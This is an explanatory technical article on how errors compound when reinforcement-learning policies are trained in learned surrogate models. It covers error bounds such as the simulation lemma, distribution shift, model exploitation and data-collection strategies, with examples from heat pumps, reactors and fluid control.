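# Compounding errors in policies trained on learned surrogate models, and how they are caught

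## What it means to train a policy on a surrogate

A surrogate is a learned model that predicts what a real system, or a slow, detailed simulator of it, would do next. Engineers use surrogates to train policies, which are rules that turn observations into actions, such as how much to heat a room at a given temperature. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical score after each one, and adjusts the policy until the total score stops rising. Training in a surrogate uses few resources. But the surrogate is always somewhat wrong, and a policy that scores well in it may do badly in the building, factory or economy where it has to work.

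*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) trains policies to run a house's heat pump. Every 15 minutes the policy receives an observation of the *state*: indoor and outdoor temperature, sunshine, the electricity price, the time of day and a short forecast. The observation is incomplete because no sensor measures the heat stored in the walls. The *action* is a number from 0 (heat pump off) to 1 (full capacity). The *reward* is the negative of a penalty. The penalty adds up how long and how far the room temperature is outside a comfort band, the cost of the electricity, and a charge of 1.33 euro cents for each compressor start, because starts wear the compressor out.

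A sequence of steps that a policy produces is a *rollout*, and the number of steps is the *horizon*, H. Here a rollout lasts 14 days, so H = 1344. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

J = E[ r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … + γ^(H−1) r(H−1) ]

E is the average over whatever is random. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the field's goal in the same form but without the discount, as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Ahmed and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 24 hours (96 steps) away counts about 38 per cent as much as a reward now.

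### Why people train on surrogates

Each of the heat-pump policies trained for five million steps. At a quarter of an hour per step, that would take about 143 years in a real house. *Counter-Dyna* (Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that methods that learn only from real interaction need years or decades of building data, and notes that a half-trained policy could drive an occupied building into unsafe states. The paper's own method, which trains partly in a surrogate, needed five weeks of data, though that data came from a simulated building.

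Training in a detailed simulator avoids the danger of training on the real system, but it is often still slow. In *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, Plotzki and Peitz (2026) trained policies to calm a layer of fluid that churns because it is hotter at the bottom than at the top. Training in the full numerical simulation took 4 hours and 11 minutes. Their surrogates ran 25.6 times faster on average, and training took 6 minutes in one surrogate and 17 in another, though neither policy was as good as the one trained in the full simulation. The speedup can be much larger in climate science. *Simulation Intelligence* (Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues, 2021) describes a global climate model that takes about 1,150 processor-hours and a learned replacement that is 110 million times faster.

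Such figures tend to leave out the time needed to generate the surrogate's training data. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, trained a policy that moves call-centre staff between telephones and back-office work. Training in the simulator alone settled after about 80 runs, or 116 seconds. After ten seconds of training in a surrogate, the policy needed fewer than five simulator runs. But the surrogate had been trained on 200 simulator runs, which take nearly five minutes at the same rate. Using the surrogate saves time overall if those runs already exist or if the policy will be retrained many times. Ghasemloo and colleagues have retraining in mind. When they changed the reward, training in the surrogate first cut retraining from 208 seconds to 90.

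### Kinds of surrogate, and the emulator's two gaps

Some surrogates learn from records of the real system, such as a year of logged temperatures and heat-pump settings. Others learn from the output of a simulator. Lavin and colleagues call a surrogate of a simulator an emulator, and describe it as "a model of a model". An emulator can misstate the simulator, and the simulator can misstate the world. Written as returns for one and the same policy:

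J(emulator) − J(reality) = [J(emulator) − J(simulator)] + [J(simulator) − J(reality)]

The left-hand side is the *return gap*, the amount by which the policy's return in the emulator exceeds its return in the real system. A team can measure the gap between emulator and simulator by running the policy in both, but measuring the gap between simulator and reality requires the real system. The two gaps can have opposite signs and offset each other, so a small total doesn't show that either one is small.

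In the heat-pump study, Ahmed and colleagues trained policies on a surrogate taken from earlier work, a low-dimensional dynamics model that predicts the next indoor temperature. The model was built with sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which picks a few terms from a large library of candidates. They then tested the policies in BOPTEST, a detailed building simulator that researchers share as a benchmark. (Building researchers call BOPTEST an emulator, a term also used for surrogates.) The better policy still performed fairly well in the simulator. In the coldest fortnight, it reduced discomfort by 90.7 per cent compared with the simulator's built-in controller, at 11.5 per cent higher cost.

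The study offers no evidence on whether the policy would work as well in a real house as in BOPTEST, and there is some reason to worry that it would not. The policy avoided compressor starts by never switching the compressor fully off. In the milder test period it ran the compressor at 9.8 per cent of capacity on average, and at times at 0.1 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that real variable-speed compressors have a minimum stable level of 10 to 20 per cent. Below that, a real compressor would presumably stop and later restart, causing the wear that the policy appeared to have eliminated. According to Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues, BOPTEST also imposes no minimum running time or start-up losses.

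Surrogates can be far larger than a rule for one temperature. The Dreamer systems compress camera images into an internal description called a *latent* state, predict how each action changes that state, and train the policy on the predicted sequences. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 instead generates the environment as video, frame by frame, in response to actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) classifies both as "world models" but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the term means. Ghasemloo and colleagues, for instance, use it for their call-centre simulator and not for the surrogate.

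Economic simulations are a third candidate. In the AI Economist, simulated workers earn income and pay taxes while a simulated planner learns a tax schedule. Lavin and colleagues suggest that learned emulators could replace some simulations of this type, which track many interacting agents and run slowly. A tax policy trained on such an emulator would be affected by both gaps. The gap between simulation and reality would be the wider one, because the AI Economist covers a small economy and omits the social aspects of human behavior.

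### The training loop, and where error enters

The basic procedure has changed little. A blog post, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, summarises a version by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. They record a human controlling the machine, use the record to build a model of the machine's transitions, and find the policy that does best in that model. They then try the policy on the machine, and if it doesn't perform well enough, they add the new experience to the record and rebuild the model.

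A surrogate's errors begin with its training data, which cover only the actions somebody took. If a thermostat never heats at three in the morning, the log holds no evidence of what heating at that hour would do. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues found that, over one-day rollouts, their temperature model was off by 0.08 °C on average under the actions the policy had actually taken, and by 0.90 °C under other actions. (Their table labels these figures root-mean-square errors and gives larger ones, 0.19 and 1.66 °C, as mean absolute errors. A mean absolute error can't exceed the root-mean-square error on the same data, so the labels are probably swapped.) Part of the difference arises because any model does better on data it was fitted to. A tenfold difference still matters, because the surrogate is meant for trying other actions.

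A fitted surrogate still has *one-step error*. Fitting adjusts the model to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, given the recorded states and actions. This favors average accuracy over the whole record, so a surrogate can be excellent for fifty quiet winter days and still be poor for the two hours in which the choice of heating matters.

During training, the policy chooses an action, the surrogate predicts the next state, and that predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. An error in one prediction can therefore carry into later ones. The training algorithm also reinforces whatever scores well, whether the score reflects good performance or an error in the surrogate.

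Once deployed, the policy encounters states that its own actions produce, and it loses advantages it had in training. For example, the policies of Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues had perfect forecasts of weather and prices, which no real building has.

Collecting new data with the current policy makes the surrogate more accurate in the states that policy visits, but perhaps only there. Plotzki and Peitz fitted one surrogate to data from random actions and kept refitting another to data from the improving policy. The refitted surrogate predicted the flows the policy produced, but was less accurate than the random-action surrogate at the flow from which every rollout starts.

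### Compounding error, distribution shift and model exploitation

These three problems have different causes, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged. They tend to occur together, and people often treat them as one.

*Compounding error* is error that grows over a rollout because each prediction feeds the next. Suppose a surrogate predicts 0.02 °C too much warmth at every quarter-hour step. If the errors simply add up, the predicted room is almost 2 °C too warm after a day. In a real house, heat loss would offset some of this error, while in an unstable system the error would grow faster than the number of steps. Replaying last Tuesday's actions through the surrogate is enough to produce compounding error, even without any policy training or unusual states.

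*Distribution shift* means that the policy reaches states unlike those in the data. In the fluid experiment, the uncontrolled fluid circulates in four cells, and the policies learned to merge these into two, which carries less heat upwards. Because random actions almost never produce a two-cell flow, the surrogate trained on them could not predict one. It failed even a single step ahead from a correct starting point, so the failure did not depend on errors accumulating. The policy trained on this surrogate stopped improving at 3.31 on a measure of heat transport where lower is better and the uncontrolled fluid scores 4.00. The policy from the refitted surrogate reached 2.97, and training in the full simulation reached 2.74.

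*Model exploitation* means that training finds actions that score well only because the surrogate is wrong about them. Suppose a hundred heating schedules would each actually cost 10 euros, and a surrogate's predictions are off by up to a euro, too high as often as too low. Training picks the schedule with the lowest predicted cost, which will be near 9 euros, so the return gap is nearly one euro even though the surrogate's average error is about zero. This can happen in a single decision and in familiar states, because it only requires a search over many options, and more search makes it worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model", and *SINDy-RL* (2024) warns of policies that overfit to a poor surrogate and then fail in the real environment.

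The three problems do make one another worse. Accumulated error carries an imagined rollout outside the region that the data cover, where the surrogate's errors are larger and give training more to exploit.

### Uncertainty, rewards and the safeguards

A surrogate's prediction of the next temperature can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data. If the log contains no day below −10 °C, for example, recording one cold week would fix that. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, such as whether somebody opens a window, and another year of the same log would not remove it. The line between them depends on what the sensors record, since a contact switch on the window would let the surrogate account for some of that randomness. Epistemic uncertainty is the one that matters for catching a bad surrogate, because it marks where the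 surrogate is likely to be wrong rather than where the system is merely variable.

The reward can be a surrogate too. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues chose not to use readings of electrical power, so they fitted a simple formula that estimates the reward from the heat-pump setting and the price. It captured 98 per cent of the variation and departed from the true reward only where the predicted temperature was already wrong. Reward formulas will not be this accurate everywhere, especially where the reward has to express what people want. But the result suggests that errors in predicting what happens next are the main concern because they carry over from step to step and make even a good reward formula inaccurate.

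Uncertainty estimates, such as the disagreement among several separately trained surrogates, should show where high scores rest on little data. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding a reward function for which the expert's policy is optimal. IRL should keep the policy close to expert behaviour while exposing it during training to the consequences of its own actions. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) singles out this exposure. Human supervision should catch the remaining errors, as in the robot-learning methods that *MILE* (2025) describes. In these methods, a person can take over at any step, ideally before a small inaccuracy has moved the robot into a state where it fails badly.

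## How small errors grow over many steps

A surrogate that is off by a few per cent at every step may do no harm over a long rollout, or it may ruin the policy, depending partly on the policy's own actions. A system whose state is a single number can show why. Let x be the distance between a chemical reactor's temperature and its target, and let u be the policy's correction.

Real system: next x = 1.05x + u

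Surrogate: next x = 0.99x + u

Without any correction, the real temperature moves 5 per cent further from its target at each step, while the surrogate predicts that it moves slightly back towards it. The one-step error is 6 per cent of the current distance from the target, whatever the policy does.

Suppose a system starts at x = 1 under a weak control, u = −0.02x. The surrogate multiplies x by 0.97 at each step and predicts about 0.22 after 50 steps, but the real system multiplies x by 1.03 and reaches about 4.4. Under a strong control, u = −0.5x, the multipliers are 0.49 in the surrogate and 0.55 in the real system, and x falls below 0.003 in both within ten steps. The surrogate's multiplier is still too low by 0.06, but the strong control shrinks x so quickly that the error doesn't build up.

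### How feedback absorbs error, and how training removes it

The strong control works because it is *closed-loop*: it chooses each action in response to the latest measured x. Suppose an operator instead runs it *open-loop*, copying its actions from a surrogate rollout and sending them to the real reactor as a fixed list. For six steps the temperature approaches its target, and x falls to 0.16. By then the remaining actions on the list are close to zero, so the temperature drifts away again. After 50 steps x is 1.23 and rising by 5 per cent a step.

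So feedback can correct for a good deal of model error. But training may remove the feedback, because the objective usually penalizes corrections. Suppose the penalty at each step is x² + cu², where c is the weight on control effort. For a system this simple, control theory has an exact formula for the best control. With c = 1, the best control in the surrogate is u = −0.61x, which also works in the real reactor. As c rises, the best control in the surrogate gets weaker, because the surrogate predicts that x will shrink even without control. Once c passes about 270, the control is too weak to stabilize the real reactor.

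At c = 1200, training in the surrogate produces the weak control, u = −0.02x. The predicted total penalty is about 25, however long the rollout. The real penalty is about 440 over 50 steps and nearly 9,000 over 100. With the same weight on effort, a designer who knew the real system would choose u = −0.105x, for a total penalty of about 133. The surrogate rollouts don't reveal the problem, because the weak control appears stable there and has a low penalty.

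### Counting errors in probability

Most surrogates have too many variables to read off multipliers like these, so theorists ask how large the return gap can get, given a limit on the one-step error. For systems with random transitions, they usually measure this error by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the surrogate and the real system give to any one event. If a machine has a 3 per cent chance of breaking down in the next step and the surrogate puts it at 2 per cent, the distance is at least 0.01. Let e be the largest such distance over all states and actions, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1.

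Suppose the surrogate and the real system start in the same state, follow the same policy, and share random draws so that they move to the same next state as often as their transition probabilities allow. While they are in the same state, the probability that they diverge at the next step is at most e. The probability that they have diverged by step t is therefore at most the smaller of te and 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the corresponding limit, min{1, He}, on the distance between the real and simulated state distributions after H steps.

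Until they part, the two runs earn the same rewards. After that the bound assumes the worst, a full point of difference at every step. The expected difference at step t is then at most te, and over the whole rollout

return gap ≤ 0 + e + 2e + … + (H − 1)e = eH(H − 1)/2, or roughly eH²/2.

For H = 100, the highest possible return is 100. The gap is at most about 5 if e = 0.001 and 50 if e = 0.01. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this quadratic growth as a major issue in learning models.

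Errors in the reward formula are less serious. An error of up to d per step adds at most dH to the gap, because a wrong reward doesn't affect the next state. With d = 0.01 and H = 100, that limit is one point, compared with about 50 for an error of the same size in the transition probabilities.

Although the bound on the gap is quadratic in H, the highest possible return also grows with H, so the bound as a share of that return grows only in proportion to H. If a task has a single score between 0 and 1 at the end of the rollout, as in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, transition errors contribute at most He to the error in the predicted score. Long rollouts still require very accurate surrogates. For the 1344-step rollouts of the heat-pump study, e would have to be below about one in 13,000 to keep the bound below 5 per cent of the highest possible return.

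The bound is only slightly pessimistic when e is small. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) construct a case that nearly attains it in *Dual-Frontier*, a study of when an agent can rely on its surrogate. The real system earns the full reward at every step after the first, while the surrogate falls with probability e per step into a state that earns nothing and has no exit. For small e and a fixed horizon H, the gap is almost exactly eH(H − 1)/2.

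### The simulation lemma and its tight form

With a discount factor γ, rewards in the distant future hardly count, so γ sets an effective horizon even if the rollout never ends. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, put this horizon at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. (Some weight remains beyond it. By their formula, coming within one point of the full discounted return takes about 460 steps.) They were designing algorithms that explore an unknown system and reach near-optimal return after a manageable number of actions. The lemma that came out of this work, now known as the *simulation lemma*, limits the return gap for any policy. In its modern form, for rewards between 0 and 1, it reads

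return gap ≤ d/(1 − γ) + γe/(1 − γ)².

The highest possible discounted return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. With e = 0.01 and a perfect reward formula, the lemma limits the gap to 99. This is almost no help to the engineer, because the gap can't exceed 100 anyway. With e = 0.02, the limit is 198, which is larger than any possible gap.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this looseness to the way the standard proof adds up errors. It lets the surrogate misplace a further share e of the probability at every step, without end, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)^t survives t steps, and the rest can never exceed 1. Their bound is

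return gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − d)/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

(Their paper's measure of transition error is twice e, so its formulas divide it by 2 where these use e.) For the same numbers, the limit is about 49.7 instead of 99. The table compares the bounds for a perfect reward formula. Each entry limits a return gap that cannot exceed 100.

| Error per step, e | H = 100, simple bound | H = 100, tight bound | γ = 0.99, simulation lemma | γ = 0.99, tight bound |
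|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 | 80.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be improved without more information about the system, because they give an example that attains it exactly. In the example, the real system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while the surrogate leaks with probability e per step into a state with no reward. This has the same effect as reducing the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − e). At γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 50, so the surrogate predicts about half the real return.

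The bound also covers the example with the roles reversed, which is more worrying. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, and a surrogate is fitted to a log that contains no breakdowns. The surrogate predicts a return of 100 when the real return is about 50, even though its prediction would have been correct at almost every step.

### When errors shrink instead of growing

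Total variation distance works poorly for quantities like temperature because it ignores how far apart two values are. If the room will be at 20.00 °C and the surrogate predicts exactly 20.02 °C, the true and predicted distributions share no outcome, so e = 1, the same as if the surrogate had predicted 90 °C. The bounds above are then useless even though the surrogate is excellent. The *Wasserstein distance* fixes this by measuring how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. When both distributions are single values, it is the difference between them, here 0.02 °C.

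Whether such an error grows depends on how strongly the system reacts to small differences in its state, which the *Lipschitz constant* K measures. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines K as the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. If two rooms start one degree apart, they are at most 0.95 degrees apart one step later when K = 0.95, but could be 1.05 degrees apart when K = 1.05.

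Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this constant to limit the error after n steps of a fixed sequence of actions. If Δ is the largest one-step error, then

error after n steps ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

Each step adds a new error of at most Δ and multiplies the existing error by at most K. In the earlier example, where the room temperature is off by 0.02 °C at every quarter-hour step, K = 1 means the errors simply add up, to at most 1.9 °C after a day. With K = 0.95 the total never exceeds 0.4 °C, because at that level old errors shrink by as much as each step adds. With K = 1.05 the upper bound after a day is 43 °C. So for a fixed sequence of actions, a one-step error that is negligible in a well-damped building can grow very large in a slightly unstable system.

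In the theorem, K is the smaller of two constants, one for the real system and one for the surrogate. If the surrogate's constant is below 1, its errors stay bounded even when the real system is unstable, provided that Δ bounds the one-step error wherever the real system goes. The reactor's surrogate has a constant of 0.99, but its one-step error is 6 per cent of x, so the error grows as the real temperature runs away. An engineer who measured the error only near the target would get a Δ that is far too small, and the resulting bound would be false.

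The bound of Asadi and colleagues treats the actions as fixed, so it leaves out the feedback that rescued the reactor. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) includes the policy but treats feedback as harmful. Its bound on the return gap requires γL(1 + P) to be below 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the real system and P is that of the policy. For the reactor at γ = 0.99, this product is 1.06 under the weak control and 1.56 under the strong one, so the bound applies to neither. The strong control looks worse because Lipschitz constants measure the size of a reaction but not its direction, so a correction towards the target counts the same as a push away from it.

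A better measure treats the policy and the system as one unit. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the rate η at which nearby states come together when the policy runs in the surrogate. Its bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γη). In the reactor's surrogate, η is 0.49 under the strong control and 0.97 under the weak one, which gives factors of about 1.9 and 25, so the strong control now looks better. But η is calculated from the surrogate, where even the weak control is stable, so it doesn't reflect the real multiplier of 1.03.

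Under the strong control, the difference between the real x and the predicted x is 0.060 after one step, 0.062 after two and 0.049 after three, and then falls towards zero. It approaches zero only because the one-step error is proportional to x. If the surrogate also missed a constant push of 0.02 per step, the difference would settle at about 0.044. Stable feedback usually leaves a bounded error like this, which doesn't depend on the horizon.

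### Copying an expert has the same problem

Much of the difficulty comes from the surrogate, which *behaviour cloning* does without. It trains a policy to copy the actions an expert took in recorded situations, as in ordinary supervised learning, and needs no reward either. Its errors still grow quadratically, for much the same reason.

Suppose the copied policy departs from the expert with probability e at each step while it is in situations that the expert's records cover. After a departure, it may reach a situation that the expert never met and that it was not trained to handle, so every remaining step may go wrong. A departure at step t can therefore reduce the score by up to H − t points, and the expected loss over the rollout is again about eH²/2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared horizon to an "inability to get back on track" after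 a mistake.

The resemblance is just as close when future rewards are discounted. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) shows that the gap between the expert's return and the copy's is at most 2e/(1 − γ)² for rewards of size at most 1, where e is the average total variation distance between their choices in the situations the expert visits. The simulation lemma also has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. At γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01 the limit is 200, which rules nothing out because returns already lie between −100 and 100.

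Better algorithms can't remove this growth without further assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that for any algorithm there are tasks on which the loss grows with H², even if the expert is perfectly consistent and the learner may interact with the system during training. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) likewise concludes that, in the worst case, the loss of behaviour cloning with discounting must grow with the square of the effective horizon.

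It is less clear how often the worst case arises in practice. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) acknowledges that many experiments have found compounding errors in behaviour cloning, and that methods which ask the expert for help during training often do better. But it notes that these comparisons typically don't isolate the effect of the loss function, the formula that scores how well the copy matches the expert. Some of the error attributed to long horizons may therefore come from a poor choice of loss. The paper also lists remedies that make the system more tolerant of errors, such as adding noise while the expert demonstrates, or training the policy so that small disturbances die out. These remedies act on the rate at which deviations fade, which also determined the outcome in the reactor example.

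DAgger and inverse reinforcement learning reduce this growth by using resources that behaviour cloning lacks. In DAgger, the expert shows what to do in situations that the learner itself has reached, which works best where an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model of the system or access to the system itself. Under suitable conditions, the loss of either method grows only in proportion to the number of steps, H.

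### What optimisation adds

The simulation lemma compares the returns of one policy in two systems, but training also requires comparing the policy that looks best in the surrogate with the policy that is best in the real system. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's real return can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the return gap. In the worst case, the surrogate underestimates the best policy's return and overestimates the chosen policy's return, each by the full gap. For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is twice 49.7, or more than 99, so even the tight bound is nearly vacuous.

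A policy's loss can be twice the surrogate's error. In a one-step example from Zhu and colleagues, two actions have true rewards of 2b and 0, and the surrogate assigns b to both, so each estimate is off by b. If training breaks the tie in favor of the worse action, the policy loses 2b.

A bigger problem than the factor of two is that all these bounds assume e holds for every state and action, including those that no log contains. Engineers can measure the error only on data from earlier policies, and training then moves the policy outside that data. In the building study by Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues, temperature errors were about ten times larger under actions that the policy had not taken. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on how much a measured error bound can worsen when the policy changes. If the new policy differs from the tested one with probability at most q at each step, the bound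 grows by up to qH(H + 1)(H + 2)/6, for rewards up to 1. With H = 100 and q = 0.0001, that adds 17 points out of 100. With q = 0.001, it adds 172 points, so the earlier test no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, and most small changes to a policy are harmless, but engineers can't tell from the test results alone which ones are.

Training also affects the sign of the errors. Zhu and colleagues prove that any policy's return gap is exactly the sum of one term for each step of a real rollout. Each term is the error in the reward plus the amount by which the error in the next state changes the surrogate's forecast of all later rewards. For a policy chosen without looking at the surrogate, some terms will be positive and others negative, and they may largely cancel. Model exploitation favours policies whose terms all have the same sign, so a trained policy's gap is likely to be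 much closer to the limit than that of an arbitrary policy with the same one-step error.

The reactor illustrates this without any randomness. For most controls of moderate strength, the surrogate's error makes little difference, but the high penalty on effort led training to one of the few controls for which the error determines the outcome.

### Tiny errors that matter and large ones that don't

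Two counterexamples in *Dual-Frontier* show that a low one-step error does not guarantee good decisions and a high one does not rule them out.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and the reward depends on reaching a good outcome. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5, both in reality and in the surrogate. Action B succeeds with probability 0.5 − e/2 in reality, but 0.5 + e/2 in the surrogate, an error of e. However small e is, the surrogate ranks B above A even though A is better, so every training update on this surrogate pushes the policy toward the worse action.

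With e = 0.01, however, choosing B only lowers the chance of success from 50 to 49.5 per cent. Such a small error reversed the ranking only because the two actions were nearly equal, which is also why the loss is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a case in which a tiny error causes a large loss in a single step, but it requires a peculiar decision rule that abandons the best action whenever the surrogate gives a positive reward to some unrelated action. A procedure that simply picks the highest predicted return can't lose more than twice the largest return gap. In practice, large losses from small errors come from long horizons or from unstable systems like the reactor.

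The other counterexample has the largest possible error. The next state has two parts, y and v. The reward depends only on y, which the surrogate predicts with exactly the right probabilities. The real system always sets v to 0, while the surrogate always sets it to 1. The predicted and real states therefore never match, so the total variation distance is 1, and every bound in the table would allow a gap of nearly 100. Yet every policy has the same return in both systems, and training on the surrogate works as well as training on the real system. The same would be true of a building surrogate that always got the humidity wrong, provided that humidity didn't affect the reward, later temperatures, or any action that matters.

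The examples suggest comparing the surrogate's error with the advantage of one action over another. Suppose the current action succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and the surrogate's estimates may be off by a percentage point. If it predicts that an alternative succeeds 75 per cent of the time, the switch is safe. If it predicts 25.5 per cent, the error is too large to tell whether the alternative is better or worse.

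Zhu and colleagues accept a proposed change to a reference policy only if its predicted advantage exceeds an upper bound on the surrogate's error plus the uncertainty from using a finite number of simulated rollouts. Otherwise, they keep the reference policy and collect data comparing it with the proposed change. They tested this rule in small artificial worlds with 16 states, four actions and horizons of up to 12 steps. Across 11,520 proposed changes, it reduced the rate of harmful changes from 5.10 to 0.30 per cent.

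They also tested a version of the rule on language models that call software tools, using a second language model as the surrogate to predict what each call would do. Llama-3.1-8B completed 63 per cent of tasks by itself, averaged over three benchmarks. It completed 51 per cent when it always adopted the revisions proposed with the surrogate's help, and 92 per cent when it adopted only those that passed the rule. The paper is still under review, and these tests mostly concern whether to revise a single proposed action. The results support adopting such revisions selectively, but they provide little evidence about errors that build up over a hundred steps.

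### Using the bounds in practice

Engineers can use the formulas most reliably in reverse, to work out how accurate a surrogate must be. If the horizon H is 100 steps and a loss of five points is tolerable, the per-step probability error should be about 0.001 for evaluating one policy and half that for choosing among policies. A team that cannot reach this accuracy can shorten the simulated rollouts, lower γ, or change the task so that deviations fade. Halving H divides the limit on the loss by four, but it also leaves out whatever happens after the rollout stops, so the policy needs another estimate of the later rewards, which will have its own errors.

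A large bound is not evidence that a policy will fail. The reactor's strong control works well, although it would fail the test in *On Training in Imagination*. A small bound means little unless the value of e came from the states that the policy visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore states the simulation lemma in terms of the average error over the policy's own states and actions. Because Lobel and Parr have shown that the bound can't get much tighter, the paper argues that progress has to come from how people train surrogates, for instance by minimising the worst-case error instead of the average error on a log.

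Certifying a policy from such bounds alone is rarely practical. Zhu and colleagues give a number of samples sufficient to certify an improvement, and for an improvement of fixed size, that number grows with roughly the fourth power of the horizon. For a toy system with 16 states, four actions, a horizon of 100, and an improvement still worth five points after deducting the surrogate's error, the formula gives about 150 million samples for each of the 64 state-action pairs at 95 per cent confidence. Fewer would probably do, since the calculation is conservative at several points. But no building or factory will supply data on anything like that scale, so teams have to measure directly how a surrogate's errors grow.

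Bounds also don't identify the cause of a failure. Suppose a policy's action earned nothing, as the surrogate had predicted. The surrogate may have wrongly predicted that a second action would fail, or the training procedure may have neglected to evaluate a third. Zhu and colleagues prove that the record of failed rollouts can be identical in both cases, however many rollouts there are. In their experiments, guesses based on these records were right 50.25 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. After they tried the neglected actions in the real system, they identified the cause every time.

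## Building and checking the surrogate

The easiest way to build a surrogate is to fit a next-state prediction model to an existing log and test it on part of the same log. The surrogate can look very accurate in this test, yet a policy trained on it can still be bad. The team's choices about data, training loss and tests determine whether it discovers the problem in time.

### Random, expert and exploratory data

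If a simulator is available, a team can sample evenly across all combinations of state and action, or record policies as they run. Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli (2025), in *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning*, compared these approaches on four standard simulated tasks. CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) has four state variables and MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill) has two. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots with many more. The recorded policies included one that acted at random, an expert at the task, and one trained to visit as wide a range of states as possible.

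Cestero and colleagues trained the surrogates on data sets of 100,000 samples, then tested their next-state predictions on data from all the sources. The table gives average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for worse ones.

| Training data | MountainCar | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread (Sobol sampling) | 1.00 | 0.98 | below −1 | below −1 |
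| Random policy | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Expert policy | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Exploring policy | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Random and expert | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Random, expert and exploring | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Spreading samples evenly works for the two small tasks but fails badly for the robots. Most combinations of joint positions and speeds never occur when a robot moves, so most of the samples describe states that no policy reaches. Expert data, by contrast, covers too narrow a range of states. The CartPole expert hardly moves the cart, so its data contains few examples of the pole falling. Adding the exploring policy's data helped, but adding the random policy's data did not.

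The mixed data set had an advantage in this comparison, because some of the test data came from the same three policies. Cestero and colleagues scored only single-step predictions and trained no policy in the surrogates. They warn that the errors may turn the predictions into noise over successive steps. The results are a good reason to include exploratory data, but they don't show how much of it a policy needs.

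### Collecting data again under the new policy

No initial data set can cover the states that a future policy will reach. Ross and Bagnell's 2012 procedure, like Abbeel and Ng's, adds data from each trial of the policy and refits the surrogate. But it draws only half of the new data from the current policy and the other half from a fixed exploratory distribution.

The surrogate needs data from both the policy's own actions and exploration, because they correct different errors. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that heating a house at three in the morning costs almost nothing, the policy will heat at three, and the next batch of data will expose the error. But if the surrogate wrongly predicts that heating before a cold spell is wasteful, the policy will never do it, so only exploration can provide the data to correct the mistake.

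*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (Thümmler and Kuroda, 2026) records how this kind of data aggregation went over several rounds. Thümmler and Kuroda simulated the collapse of a star's core, using a neural network in place of the simulator's calculation of how neutrinos and matter affect each other in each grid cell. In what they call the closed loop, the network's output passes through the rest of the simulator and returns as input at the next step. Errors therefore compound much as they do when a policy runs in a surrogate, although nothing in this system chooses actions. They counted how many steps each run completed before the simulator's own checks stopped it, for instance because a signal would have travelled faster than light.

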